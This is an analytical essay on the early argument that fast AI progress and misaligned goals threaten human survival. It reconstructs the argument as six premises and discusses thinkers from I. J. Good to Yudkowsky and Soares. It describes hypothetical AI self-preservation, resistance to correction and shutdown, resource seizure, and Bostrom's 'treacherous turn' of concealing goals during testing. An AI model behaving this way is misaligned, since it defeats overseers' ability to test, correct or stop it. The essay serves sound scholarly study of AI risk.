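# The early argument that fast AI progress and misaligned goals threaten human survival

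## The early texts and the terms they use

Between 1965 and about 2016, a small group of mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists developed an argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) threatens human survival. In outline, the argument runs as follows. Engineers will probably eventually build a machine that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. That work includes designing machines, so such a machine could help build a better one, and before long machines might far exceed any person. A capable machine will pursue whatever goals it happened to be given when it was built, and intelligence alone doesn't make those goals humane. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials and without interference, but people need the same resources and may well interfere. If the machines' abilities grew faster than people could notice and correct a mistake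 in the goals, humanity could die out or permanently lose control of its future.

### The terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. The term includes a world in which people live in comfort but machines that nobody can ever replace make every important decision. Chimpanzees are in roughly that position today, alive but dependent on humans for what happens to their forests. A pandemic that killed half the world's population would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild.

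Most programs are narrow. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster cannot draft a lease. A general machine intelligence could learn chess, draft the lease and trace a fault in a car engine, each about as well as a capable person. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as the average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one perhaps as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In Brundage's (2015) summary in the journal *Futures*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as a system that vastly exceeds human levels of intelligence in virtually all areas. A machine that outdid the best scientists, negotiators and programmers at their own work would meet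 that definition.

For these writers, a goal shows in what a machine does and need not involve feeling. The British statistician I. J. Good (1962) answered the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel no pleasure or pain. He replied that homing missiles "behave as if they were motivated", and added that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain after all. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) uses the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine. Nobody could tell from its code that it would beat the champion Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searches for winning positions and not for losing ones. Winning is its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. Keeping its queen is an instrumental goal, which it pursues only as far as that helps it win.

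Misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals that differ from those its makers intended or people would endorse. An early example comes from a dispute between the computer scientist Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. Hibbard had proposed machines that learn to recognise human happiness in faces and voices and then take that happiness as their motive. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might behave well while it was weak but, once powerful, fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces that satisfied the learned test. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* reproduces Hibbard's reply that a machine able to control a galaxy could surely tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Such a machine no doubt could, but it might still be misaligned, because recognising a difference does not give a machine a motive to act on it.

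Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that a misaligned machine could endanger people through indifference, because people need scarce resources to live and the machine may have other uses for those resources. They dismissed the "robot rebellion", in which machines resent their low status, as science fiction.

### The texts from 1965 to 2015

The series begins with Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which he based on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. Much of the paper concerns how a brain, or a machine built somewhat like one, might store and recall meaning, and the famous passage takes up only a few lines. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. He wrote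 that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Quotations of the passage often omit that condition. Chalmers ended his at "need ever make", and the film-maker James Barrat complained in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, that writers almost always leave it out. The condition matters because the passage offers no means of control other than learning from the machine how to keep it in check. Good (1959) had already raised this worry in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, where he predicted an "explosion" and wrote that it might lead to "a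 Utopia" or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good's 1965 paper opens with the hopeful claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat reports that Good later took this back in a short third-person autobiography, written in 1998 when he won a prize. Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy after Good died in 2009. In it, Good said he had written the sentence "during the Cold War" and "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He compared people to lemmings and thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

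The IEEE Computer Society lists Good as a recipient of its 1998 Computer Pioneer Award, which confirms the occasion for the note. The note's remark that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image" also appears in the opening passage of the 1965 paper. The rest of the wording depends on Barrat's transcription. Barrat's account is credible, but he overstates the change when he calls it a "U-turn". Good wrote "suspects", and he had already named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959, so the change over forty years was in which outcome he thought likelier.

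In *The coming technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the idea a popular name, the Singularity. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware was improving steadily, and he expected the human era to end shortly afterwards. He thought this intelligence could come from computers, from people closely linked to computers, or from biological improvement of the human brain. He considered prohibition futile because each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else makes it. Good's note of 1998 gives much the same reason for pessimism.

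Bostrom, then at Oxford, shifted attention from the growth of intelligence to the choice of goals. His *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips and which turns the earth, and then parts of space, into facilities for making them. Writers on the subject have used this example ever since. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a more general reason for concern, arguing that self-improving systems of many designs would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources.

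In the same year, the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* included a chapter by Yudkowsky (2008), *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) remarked that he knew of no major works on the topic to cite. His main addition was a warning against imagining machines as people. Humans share one brain design, while the space of possible minds is enormous, and two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. Intuitions about other humans are therefore a poor guide to machines.

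Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small research charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2010, he and colleagues there wrote a brief that summarised the whole case in a few pages and added a research programme, "Friendly AI", to build machines with benevolent motives that would stay stable as the machines improved themselves. They were more cautious than the brief's reputation suggests, saying that they could not be very confident that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades and that they did not see it as their job to predict whether the outcome would be good or bad.

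Also in 2010, Chalmers became the first prominent academic philosopher to treat the idea at length. He observed that Good's article had been "largely unappreciated at the time" and that later discussion had mostly taken place outside universities. He contributed a clearer form for the argument, setting out the route from AI to AI+ to AI++ as numbered premises so that an opponent could see exactly what to deny. He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a war, a lack of desire or deliberate prevention. He also collected earlier forecasts. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge had predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Yudkowsky had predicted a singularity by 2021, in a 1996 article he later marked obsolete. Chalmers said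 he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put its probability before 2100 at over one half.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, reviewed the evidence for and against the claims that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI has a good chance of following, and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value while a controlled one would benefit them enormously. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom named two theses about goals that later writers treat as the centre of the argument. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals share instrumental goals such as surviving and acquiring resources.

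In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky returned to Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. He identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much a system's intelligence improves when it uses that intelligence to build better minds. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the earlier arguments together, covering the paths to superintelligence, its dangers and the strategies open to humanity. It reached a far wider public than any earlier text. In 2015 Nate Soares, the new head of MIRI, summarized the case for general readers in *Four Background Claims*. He and colleagues also published *Corrigibility*, on the technical problem of designing a machine that would let its makers correct it or switch it off.

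These writers did not reach their conclusions separately. Yudkowsky, Salamon, Muehlhauser and Soares all worked at the same institute, Omohundro spoke at its annual Singularity Summit in 2007, and Chalmers began working on the question after an invitation to the 2009 summit. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently, and the argument has to be judged on its premises.

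### Programmed machines and trained ones

Later critics often object that the early writers worried about a kind of machine that nobody went on to build, a hand-written program that has its goal stated in its code and improves itself by editing that code. The description fits the Singularity Institute's work of 2010 well. Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was mainly a software problem in need of new insight. They pictured a system that might make a million successive changes to its own code, none of which could be allowed to go catastrophically wrong. They hoped that, because computer chips behave almost perfectly predictably, engineers could obtain strong guarantees about what such a system was trying to do, including how it would rewrite itself. They described the system's preferences as a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome so that the system can choose the action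 with the best expected score.

Other early writers considered approaches besides programming an AI directly. Good believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely "incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry", and he took his theory of the brain from the psychologist Donald Hebb, whose work also inspired early neural networks. Chalmers listed four routes to AI: direct programming, machine learning, artificial evolution and the simulation of a brain neuron by neuron. He doubted only direct programming. Even the 2010 brief suggests that a machine might have to learn human values by watching and questioning people, since those values are too complicated to write down as a list.

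Today's leading systems are trained neural networks. Engineers write a short program that sets up a network of simple units, connected by billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. The program feeds the network a passage of text, has it predict the next fragment, and compares the prediction with the real text. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better, and repeats this over trillions of fragments. Further training strengthens the kinds of answer that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as a test on a piece of code. No one writes the finished weights by hand, and researchers can only partly work out from them how the system arrives at what it does.

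Some of the early worries are weaker under this method. A program that follows one badly worded line literally is a poor model of a network that has learned the ordinary meaning of instructions from a vast amount of human writing. But the hope of 2010 is also weaker, because an engineer cannot open a trained network and find its goal as one might find Deep Blue's search for winning positions. Yudkowsky had compared the early enthusiasm for neural networks to alchemy. He described a path to catastrophe in which researchers build AI through "accretion of working algorithms", do not deeply understand the result, and still believe that it will be friendly. He underestimated the method, but his description of the position it would leave researchers in was more accurate.

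Self-improvement also works differently for trained networks. Developers ordinarily produce a better system by running a new round of training, rather than the network editing its own weights one by one. Training takes chips, data and time, which affects how fast any intelligence explosion could go. An explosion is still possible, because a system that can write programs can also help improve the program that trains its successor. Chalmers had allowed for this when he classed machine learning as an "extendible" method, meaning that people who have produced an AI with it can go on to improve the learning algorithm and prolong the learning. The concept of a utility function is harder to apply to trained networks. Training rewards a network for certain outputs, but the network need not contain anything that represents the reward or aims at it. It may have acquired a loose collection of habits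 instead of the single final goal that the early writers assumed.

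## The argument laid out in six premises

The early writers shared most of the argument's parts, but they never agreed on one wording, and each left some part unstated. Together, their texts contain six premises and a conclusion.

P1. Engineers will build machines that match human intelligence, and then machines that exceed it.

P2. Such a machine would improve quickly until it was far beyond human level.

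P3. Unless researchers solve a hard technical problem, the machine's goals will not match human interests.

P4. Almost any goals of that kind give the machine reason to take resources and to resist correction.

P5. The machine could overcome human opposition.

P6. Researchers will not solve the technical problem in time.

Conclusion. An existential catastrophe is likely.

The technical problem in P3 and P6 is how to build a machine whose goals match what people want, or would want on reflection, and still match as the machine becomes more capable. The Singularity Institute's Friendly AI programme worked on this problem, which researchers now call alignment.

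### What each premise contributes

P1 is the premise that someone will build the machine. If nobody does, because it is impossible or because people decide against it, the other premises describe something that never happens. P1 doesn't depend on when the machine is built. In MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015), Soares wrote that his colleagues tended not to have strong beliefs about when such a machine would arrive, though they thought it likely within a century if no catastrophe intervened.

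P2 is about speed. In Yudkowsky's version, from MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), a sufficiently smart AI gets large returns from things it can do quickly, such as improving its own algorithms or buying or stealing server time, and it reaches very high intelligence before it runs out of such things. Without P2 the argument is much less urgent. If a machine took forty years to go from human level to superintelligence, people would have that long to notice a bad goal in a version too weak to do much harm.

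P3 holds that intelligence does not bring good goals with it. If it did, superintelligence would be excellent news rather than a danger. Soares gave the example of a machine that carries out whatever plans it predicts will lead to a future without cancer. The shortest path it finds might involve kidnapping people for experiments, and it would resist attempts to alter it because those would slow it down.

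A mismatch of goals need not hurt anyone, however. A machine whose only goal was to list prime numbers on the computer it already had would be useless to its owners but no threat to them. P4 gives the reason to expect worse, which is that a machine trying to make the list longer would have reason to acquire more computers and to stop its owners from switching it off. It could also use the matter in people's bodies to build those computers, since, as Yudkowsky put it, "you are made of atoms it can use for something else".

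P5 concerns power. If people could always switch a machine off, one with bad goals might do damage but would not threaten human survival. In Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom replied that a superintelligent agent could presumably foresee the attempt and take precautions. He asked whether the other great apes would stand a much better chance against us if every human had a little off-switch at the back of the neck. The comparison assumes that the machine is as far above people as people are above apes, so it works only if what P2 describes, or something else, has already produced a gap of that size.

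The argument needs P6 because there is no threat under P3 if researchers solve the technical problem first. Bostrom argued that engineers could not rely on keeping a new machine in a closed environment until it had behaved well for a long time, because it might later make a "treacherous turn". He described this in a passage of *Superintelligence* reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagined an AI with the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, the best way to do that is to give helpful answers, show a delightful personality and earn money. Once it is clever enough, it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would be more reliable. By then it would have done well on every test, and it hides the idea if it isn't yet strong enough to prevail.

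The story shows that good test results are weaker evidence than they look, but Bostrom's answer creates a problem. If machines with good and bad goals would behave identically in every test, no amount of good behaviour could count in a machine's favour. Engineers can still learn something by testing a machine too weak to plan a deception, and they may find evidence other than behaviour, for instance by examining how the machine works inside.

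The premises also support one another. In 2015 the information scholar Sebastian Benthall restated Bostrom's argument as numbered propositions so that readers could check its logic more easily. In Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper*, instrumental convergence explains why a machine would try to improve its own intelligence, whereas in P4 it explains why a machine would take resources that people need. P4 therefore supports P2. P2 in turn supports P5, because a machine that improves quickly may leave everyone else behind, and P6, because rapid improvement shortens the time that researchers have. Someone who doubts that machines would improve quickly therefore has reason to doubt P5 and P6 as well.

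That doubt alone does not refute P5. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a philosophical review of the arguments for catastrophe, describes two routes to power that require no leap in intelligence. Software is easy to copy, so many merely capable systems might act together. People might also hand over power voluntarily, as when an army gives an AI control of its drones.

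### The giant cheesecake fallacy

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter parodies arguments about the future that leap from capability to actuality "without considering the necessary intermediate of motive". In the parody, a futurist argues that the size of the cheesecake you can bake depends on your intelligence, so a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities. The futurist concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, but gives no reason why a superintelligence would bake them.

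The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded, has a page called *Giant cheesecake fallacy* that reproduces a version of the passage with two more serious examples. In one, a powerful AI could overwhelm all human resistance and wipe out humanity, so we should not build it. In the other, a powerful AI could develop medical technologies that save millions of lives, so we should build it. Both arguments leave out the same step, which the passage adds in brackets: "And the AI would decide to do so."

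An argument from P1, P2 and P5 alone would commit the giant cheesecake fallacy. Those premises describe a machine that exists, has become far more intelligent than people and could defeat them, but they give no reason to think that it would try. P3 and P4 supply the motive. In a comment printed with Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Colin Allen took Yudkowsky to mean that anyone who predicts a strongly utopian or dystopian outcome commits this fallacy. On that reading, Yudkowsky's own argument would commit it too. But a prediction of disaster commits the fallacy only if it leaves out the motive, so the full argument avoids it if P3 and P4 are sound.

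Yudkowsky also applied the test to the popular pessimistic view that any machine able to rewrite its own code would remove the restrictions its makers had built in. A machine's ability to change its motives does not give it a reason to do so.

In the passage, Yudkowsky warned that nobody can make general statements about "AIs", because possible minds vary so much. This fits awkwardly with P4, which is a general statement about nearly all AIs. He can hold both views because P4 concerns what would help a machine reach its goals, whatever those goals are. Energy, for example, is useful both for making paperclips and for curing diseases. This reasoning applies only to machines that pursue goals over time. Bales and colleagues pointed out that both the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis assume that machines do this. A trained network with only a loose collection of habits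 might fall outside P4.

### Five statements of the case

In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel complained that he had never seen a clear logical argument for the Singularity Institute's position, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics. In an essay carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he called the position the "Scary Idea". It held that progress towards advanced general AI without a design for a provably harmless one is highly likely to end the human race. He therefore constructed the argument himself from four ideas he had met in discussions and online.

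The first was that a mind drawn at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans. The second was that human value is complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon drift into having little respect for them. The third was that a "hard takeoff", in which an AI repeatedly improves itself and massively increases its intelligence, is fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and that humans would have little hope of stopping it. The last was that a hard takeoff is highly likely to produce a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist, unless it starts from a provably friendly design. Goertzel combined these into one argument, that if someone builds an advanced AI without a provably friendly design, it will probably have a hard takeoff, which will probably lead to a superhuman mind too far from human values to keep humans around.

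Goertzel granted that the reasoning made sense for anyone who accepted the premises. He found the idea about random minds reasonably plausible but agreed much less with the other three, doubting among other things that human values are fragile. He had a stake in the dispute, since he was building a general AI called OpenCog and readers had told him they hoped it would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody. But he knew the institute well, as he had held the title of director of research there while it helped fund his project, and his complaint was fair at the time. Chalmers's numbered premises, published the same year, covered the route to superintelligence but not the harm that might follow.

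Clearer statements came later. Yudkowsky published his five theses in 2013, Bostrom devoted a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) to whether doom is the default outcome, and Soares wrote his four claims in 2015. The table lists these alongside Goertzel's version and the Singularity Institute's 2010 brief.

| | Yudkowsky and colleagues (2010) | Yudkowsky (2013) | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | Soares (2015) | Goertzel's version (2010) |
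|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: machines at and beyond human level | Possible within decades, with no confident date | No thesis | Argued in earlier chapters | Likely within a century, barring catastrophe | Only an "if" |
| P2: rapid improvement | May be sudden | Intelligence explosion thesis | Argued in earlier chapters | No separate premise | Hard takeoff "fairly likely" |
| P3: mismatched goals | Human values are extremely complicated | Orthogonality, complexity and fragility of value | Orthogonality thesis | Not beneficial by default | Random minds are unfriendly and human value is fragile |
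| P4: reason to take resources and resist correction | AIs may have other uses for scarce resources | Convergent instrumental goals thesis | Instrumental convergence thesis | Only in examples | Only in an aside |
| P5: power to overcome opposition | Assumed | Assumed | First superintelligence may gain a decisive advantage | Argued, as the "most uncertain claim" | Humans have "little hope" of stopping a takeoff |
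| P6: no solution in time | AI may outpace safety measures | Friendliness takes much extra work, and careless projects have the advantage | Tests may mislead | Little effort goes into safety | Only an "if" |
| Conclusion | AI "could cause human extinction" | A careful project needs a lead over its rivals | Extinction "could easily" follow | Extremely good or extremely bad outcome | Human extinction highly likely |

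None of the five argues for all six premises. Yudkowsky's list has no thesis on P1, and Goertzel turned P1 into a condition. Bostrom argued for P1, but before chapter 8, the chapter on doom. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, traces the case for superintelligence as a serious possibility this century to chapters 2–5. It traces the machine's power to chapter 6 and the two theses about goals to chapter 7. The short argument in chapter 8 depends on those six chapters.

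Soares defended P1 more fully than the others in the table, but he had no separate premise about speed. He claimed that machines could become much more intelligent than humans, without saying how fast. He brought up speed later, when he argued that a machine able to do science faster or better than people "could quickly gain" a technological or strategic advantage over them. He called this his most uncertain claim, though he still expected the answer to be "a clear 'yes'". His uncertainty is understandable, because without P2 nothing in his list guarantees that one machine pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. He argued instead that the technologically superior group has often dominated its rival in past human conflicts, and that people coordinate slowly and poorly compared with what networked software could achieve.

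Goertzel left P4 out of his four ideas, except for a remark that an unfriendly mind might be willing to repurpose our molecules for its own ends. He therefore barely explains why a machine that doesn't share human values wouldn't keep humans around. Omohundro had published an explanation two years earlier. Goertzel's version is weaker on this point than the argument he was criticising, although most of his objections concern other premises.

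P6 is the premise with the least support in all five texts. Yudkowsky's list comes closest to an argument for it. He reasoned that a friendly machine must keep its goals fixed through perhaps a billion successive changes to itself, whereas an intelligence explosion might begin with a much cruder machine that rewrites itself by trial and error. Careless builders therefore have less to do than careful ones and will tend to finish first. But he described the extra difficulty as "bounded", meaning that enough work could overcome it, and he concluded that the work should start early. Soares compared the billions of dollars going into more capable AI with the small effort going into safety. Neither man claimed that researchers would fail, and both wanted to recruit people to work on the problem.

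### Where "could" becomes "would"

All six premises could be true without catastrophe following. A superintelligent machine could exist, have goals that don't match human interests, have reason to take resources and resist correction, and be able to win, yet not act on those reasons. Most shoppers have a reason to leave without paying, but they pay anyway. Yudkowsky conceded this point in his third thesis, noting that an AI that did love you would not want to break you apart for spare atoms. P4 therefore has to mean that the machine would usually act on its reasons, which requires that it have no strong goal against doing so.

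The argument also requires that the machine take enough resources to end human life or human control. A machine that took only one power station would leave nearly everyone unaffected, but Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined superintelligent AIs that harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. With these two steps added, the conclusion follows from the premises, provided that "intelligence" means the same thing throughout, which some critics deny.

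The premises make different kinds of claim. P5 is only about what a machine could do, which is enough because P4 covers the motive. P4 is a claim about most possible goals. P1, P2, P3 and P6 are predictions, so it isn't enough to show that they might come true. Goertzel made this objection to the whole argument, and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith later assigned probabilities to the premises of a similar argument.

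P1 is the best supported of the predictions. Soares answered three reasons for doubting it. The first is that brains do something no computer can copy. He replied that brains are physical systems, and that a uniquely human quality such as conscious experience would matter only if machines couldn't solve problems without it. The second is that general intelligence is too complex for people to program for many centuries. Soares replied that the genus *Homo* split from its relatives only 2.8 million years ago, so whatever sets humans apart evolved in little time. The third is that humans may already be near the limit of possible intelligence. He thought this as unlikely as a law that no aircraft could fly faster than a bird, and said that physics seems to allow a simulated brain to run thousands of times faster than a living one.

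These replies establish that such machines are possible. The claim that they will be built also depends on people continuing to try, and the evidence that people will do so has grown since 2015. Yudkowsky and Soares draw on this evidence in their 2025 restatement of the case, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a review in Lawfare, some AI company executives explicitly plan to build superintelligence and have strong profit incentives to succeed.

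P2 is worded less cautiously than the evidence for it. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the first AI with humanlike research abilities "might be able to" reach superintelligence rapidly. By 2013 Yudkowsky was arguing that the intelligence explosion "will hit very high levels". Bales and colleagues observed that both Chalmers and Bostrom knew a process of self-improvement could be possible without actually taking place.

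P3 depends on the argument's largest step from "could" to "would". Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could have almost any final goal. P3 is the claim that, unless researchers solve the technical problem, a superintelligence will have a goal that conflicts with human interests. Getting from the first claim to the second requires an account of how machines acquire their goals. Yudkowsky's complexity thesis is about a superintelligence with randomly generated goals, and Goertzel's first idea was about a mind drawn at random. But engineers do not choose designs at random. Most ways of bolting aircraft parts together produce something that cannot fly, yet nearly all aircraft that leave the factory can, because engineers chose the arrangement and tested it. Bales and colleagues, crediting a later paper by Goertzel, made the related point that human intentions, technical limits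 and training materials will probably constrain the goals of real systems.

The aircraft comparison supports the critics only if engineers can choose and test a machine's goals as they do a wing. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they can. In *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, they separate two claims that earlier texts tended not to distinguish. The first is that a superintelligence "could in principle" pursue any final goal. The second is that, in practice, current methods can produce an enormous variety of final goals that researchers find hard to predict or shape. The second claim would support P3 if true, but it is about how training works, so establishing it requires evidence from trained systems and not just a survey of possible minds.

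P6 is a prediction about what people will do as well as what researchers will discover. Developers could decline to build the machine until someone had solved the problem, but P1 and P6 together imply that they won't wait. Bales and colleagues gave several reasons why developers might go ahead: some people would not take the danger seriously, companies and governments would compete, and a system might appear safe until it was in use. The brief of 2010 had already argued that the benefits of AI and the advantages it gives to competitors would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. These are reasons to expect developers to hurry, but they don't show that developers would build the machine before researchers solved the problem.

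The wording of the conclusion has grown stronger over the years. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that a broad range of AI designs "could cause human extinction". That same year, Goertzel named Bostrom among the thinkers who did not accept the Scary Idea. By 2014 Bostrom was more pessimistic, but he still hedged. He argued that the first superintelligence may have the power to shape the future, could easily have goals unlike ours, and would likely have reasons to acquire resources without limit. He concluded that humanity "could easily" quickly become extinct as a result. The Karlsruhe map calls existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome". The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* makes Bostrom's claim sound much more certain by quoting him without the word "plausible", as holding that the "default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe".

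The 2025 book made the strongest claim. In a sentence quoted in *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The sentence treats P2 to P5 as close to certain, but its "if" clause contains both P1 and P6, so it leaves open whether people will build superintelligence and whether better techniques will arrive first. A reader who expects those techniques in time could accept the claim and still think a catastrophe unlikely.

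## What the argument means by intelligence

In the six premises, "intelligence" means whatever lets a machine design its successor, outwit people and pursue a goal. The writers who developed the argument defined the word in several ways, but all of them judged intelligence by what a system can achieve and left consciousness aside. They differed over how to compare a system that is superb at one task, such as Deep Blue at chess, with one that is fairly good at thousands, such as a biologist who plays chess badly.

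### Four definitions

Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Deep Blue doesn't qualify, because it cannot design an experiment, and neither does the biologist. The definition sets a threshold but gives no way to rank anything below it. Its advantage is that it needs no common scale, because a machine that beat everyone at every activity would come out ahead however the activities were weighted.

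Yudkowsky proposed a number. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, a post of October 2008, he ranked all the possible outcomes by how well they suit a system's preferences. The next step is to find what share of them are at least as good as the outcome the system achieved. The smaller the share, the smaller the target it hit:

optimization power in bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

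A system that achieves the best of 1,024 outcomes scores 10 bits, and one that hits a one-in-a-million target scores about 20. Deep Blue easily outscores the biologist at chess. But the score doesn't measure importance or difficulty. In Yudkowsky's example, a single switch decides whether the world survives, and setting it correctly scores one bit. He therefore defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means hitting small targets in many fields, not just one, without using vast resources. By that definition the biologist is more intelligent than Deep Blue, since she can also run a laboratory and persuade a committee to fund it. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody could calculate the exact number of bits for most real problems.

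The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed some 70 definitions and condensed them into one, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They included goals because, as they explained in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an agent with no objective would show no observable intelligence. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the formal version, which is usually written like this:

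Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that gives out rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. The sum includes every environment that a computer could produce and whose total reward is limited. Deep Blue would collect reward in chess and almost nothing elsewhere, while the biologist would do passably in many environments.

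That verdict depends on the choice of programming language, which affects how long each program is. In a language designed around chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments and would carry enormous weight. Hibbard (2008) proved that the measure is biased unless something constrains this choice. Even with such a constraint, nobody can compute the sum for a real agent.

Legg and Hutter also disagreed with Yudkowsky about efficiency. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they called adding resource limits to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong". By contrast, the AI researcher Pei Wang, whose definition appears in the survey *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), made coping with too little knowledge and too few resources central to intelligence. The difference affects how to judge the intelligence of a program like Deep Blue, which won by examining vastly more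 positions than any human player could.

Bostrom's definition of intelligence matters most for the argument about goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote him as defining it roughly as "the capacity for instrumental reasoning", or skill at finding means to an end. Deep Blue has this skill only in chess. It could not hire an expert from another field, such as a biologist, whereas a biologist who wanted to win a correspondence chess game could buy a chess program and copy its moves.

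### The case that machines can match and exceed people

P1 is the premise that engineers will build machines that match and then exceed human intelligence. It requires only that machines do the intellectual work people do, and then do it better, so it doesn't need an agreed scale of intelligence. Soares's case for MIRI in 2015 was that brains are physical, that human intelligence evolved quickly and that nothing suggests humans are near a ceiling.

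Soares wrote that a computer can in principle reproduce a brain's behaviour if "certain versions of the Church-Turing thesis hold". The original thesis concerns what a person could calculate by following rules, but the argument depends on a stronger version that covers physical processes. That version is unproven, though nobody has found a process in the brain that violates it. His claim also leaves open how much computing power the imitation would take.

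The evolutionary evidence is more relevant to how hard a general machine would be to build. Soares inferred from the short time in which humans evolved that the building blocks must already have been present in chimpanzees, and that a fairly short list of insights might be enough to build such a machine. Dolphins are also clever, and their last common ancestor with humans was the size of a mouse, so some of the blocks may be much older. This shows only that the last step was short. Evolution took more than three billion years to produce anything like a mouse. Soares acknowledged that someone could expect mouse-level intelligence to take centuries, but found that hard to believe given the pace of AI research. The comparison with chimpanzees may also overstate the brain's contribution, because much of what people can do comes from language and from earlier generations' knowledge.

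The case against a ceiling is the strongest of the three. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, while a data centre has neither limit. Soares expected machines to run faster than people and to use their computing resources better. Some critics reply that faster thinking would achieve little, because researchers spend their time waiting for experiments. Soares answered that many experiments can be sped up, and that a team thinking a thousand times faster would at least invent better tools. Some experiments can't be sped up much, since a trial of whether a drug prolongs life takes years however clever its designers are. Such delays limit how fast a machine could make discoveries, but they are no reason to think that machines must stop at human level.

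### One general ability or many skills

The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known critic of the idea of a general ability. Soares associated him with the view that humans have only a collection of special-purpose modules. In the strongest form of this view, computers will keep improving at narrow tasks such as chess or driving but never acquire "generality", because it doesn't exist. Soares replied that people readily master fields that were utterly foreign to their ancestors, such as calculus and landing helicopters. He allowed that general intelligence presumably consists of several faculties working together, which is a substantial concession to Hanson's view of how the mind works.

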